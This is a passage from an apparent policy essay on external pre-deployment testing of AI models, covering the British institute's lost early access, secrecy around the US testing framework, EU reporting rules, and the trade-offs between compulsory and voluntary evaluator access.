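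On October 11 the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed its request. American developers could again give the institute early access without falling out with the White House, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). The reversal came too late for the institute to test the models released in the meantime before the public used them.

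Nothing suggests that either company had become hostile to the institute, so a developer's stance towards an evaluator can change for reasons outside both organisations. An evaluator in another country therefore faces a risk that METR, which is based in California, does not.

### Government tests that the public cannot see

Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit, sued under the Freedom of Information Act for documents about the US testing framework and reached an agreement with the administration in September 2026. But in November the Office of the National Cyber Director declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

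Some secrecy is reasonable, because tests for weapons knowledge may draw on classified material and developers shouldn't see the questions in advance. But neither reason applies to the framework's basic rules, such as which models it covers, how long the tests last, who decides whether a model has passed and what happens if it fails.

Without those rules, outsiders can't tell how likely an approved model is to be flawed. Suppose again that half of all models have a serious flaw and that the government approves every sound one. With a strict test that catches 80% of the flawed models, it approves 60 out of 100 models. Ten of those are flawed, so the chance that an approved model is flawed is again 17%. With a lax test that catches only 20%, it approves 90 models, 40 of them flawed, and the chance is 44%. A reader who considers the two kinds of test equally likely should put the chance at one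 in three, since 50 of the 150 approvals across both tests would go to flawed models. A description of the test would let her choose between 17% and 44% without revealing the test's questions.

After American agencies approved Anthropic's Fable model, Amazon took its own findings about the model to Anthropic. Outsiders can't tell whether the agencies looked for the same problem and missed it, found it and judged it acceptable, or never tested for it. Each case would require a different fix to the tests.

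Secrecy between a company and a government also keeps findings out of the public record. If government testers report a flaw privately and the company fixes it, its users are safer, but other developers may have the same flaw and never hear of it. The EU's arrangement is only partly better. The AI Office receives a full report on each model, including at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. The public gets a summary only where one is necessary, and companies may remove sensitive commercial information from it.

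### Compulsory and voluntary access

The strongest argument for compulsory access is that nobody can end it with a request. Legislators can weaken a law, as the EU did in 2026 when it postponed the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems until December 2027 and August 2028. But they had to vote on that change in public, and everyone affected could know about it in advance. The British institute, by contrast, lost its access through a request that became public only when journalists reported it.

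Written rules also give outsiders a standard for judging companies. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) compared the Code's requirements with the practices of eight developers, including Meta, which had refused to sign the Code, and Chinese companies such as DeepSeek. Such comparisons can still make a company look bad if it ignores the Code.

Voluntary access can go much deeper than the rules in the table require. Anthropic let a METR team work inside the company for eleven weeks and showed it data on training compute, which none of those rules would have obliged it to do for an outside nonprofit. Developers might also treat a legal minimum as the most they need to offer. A company that would have given a trusted evaluator six weeks may instead offer the 20 business days in the Code, and no regulator could object.

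A legal requirement that nobody checks can be worse than it looks, because people trust legal requirements. Gujarat's audits, for example, were compulsory but unreliable. The EU has the legal power to check but only a small staff to do it. The United States has more leverage over developers, since most of the leading ones are American, but it has used it to gain access for its own testers and has told the public little about what they do.

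Europe could offset some of its staff shortage by having the Commission appoint independent experts. These experts wouldn't depend on the developer for their next invitation, and each could spend months on one model while the Office's employees handle everything else. The Act allows such an evaluation only when a company's documents leave its compliance unclear or when the Commission is investigating a systemic risk. Evaluating models chosen at random might therefore not qualify, but a developer that admitted only friendly evaluators, and only for a few days, would give the Commission good reason to look more closely.
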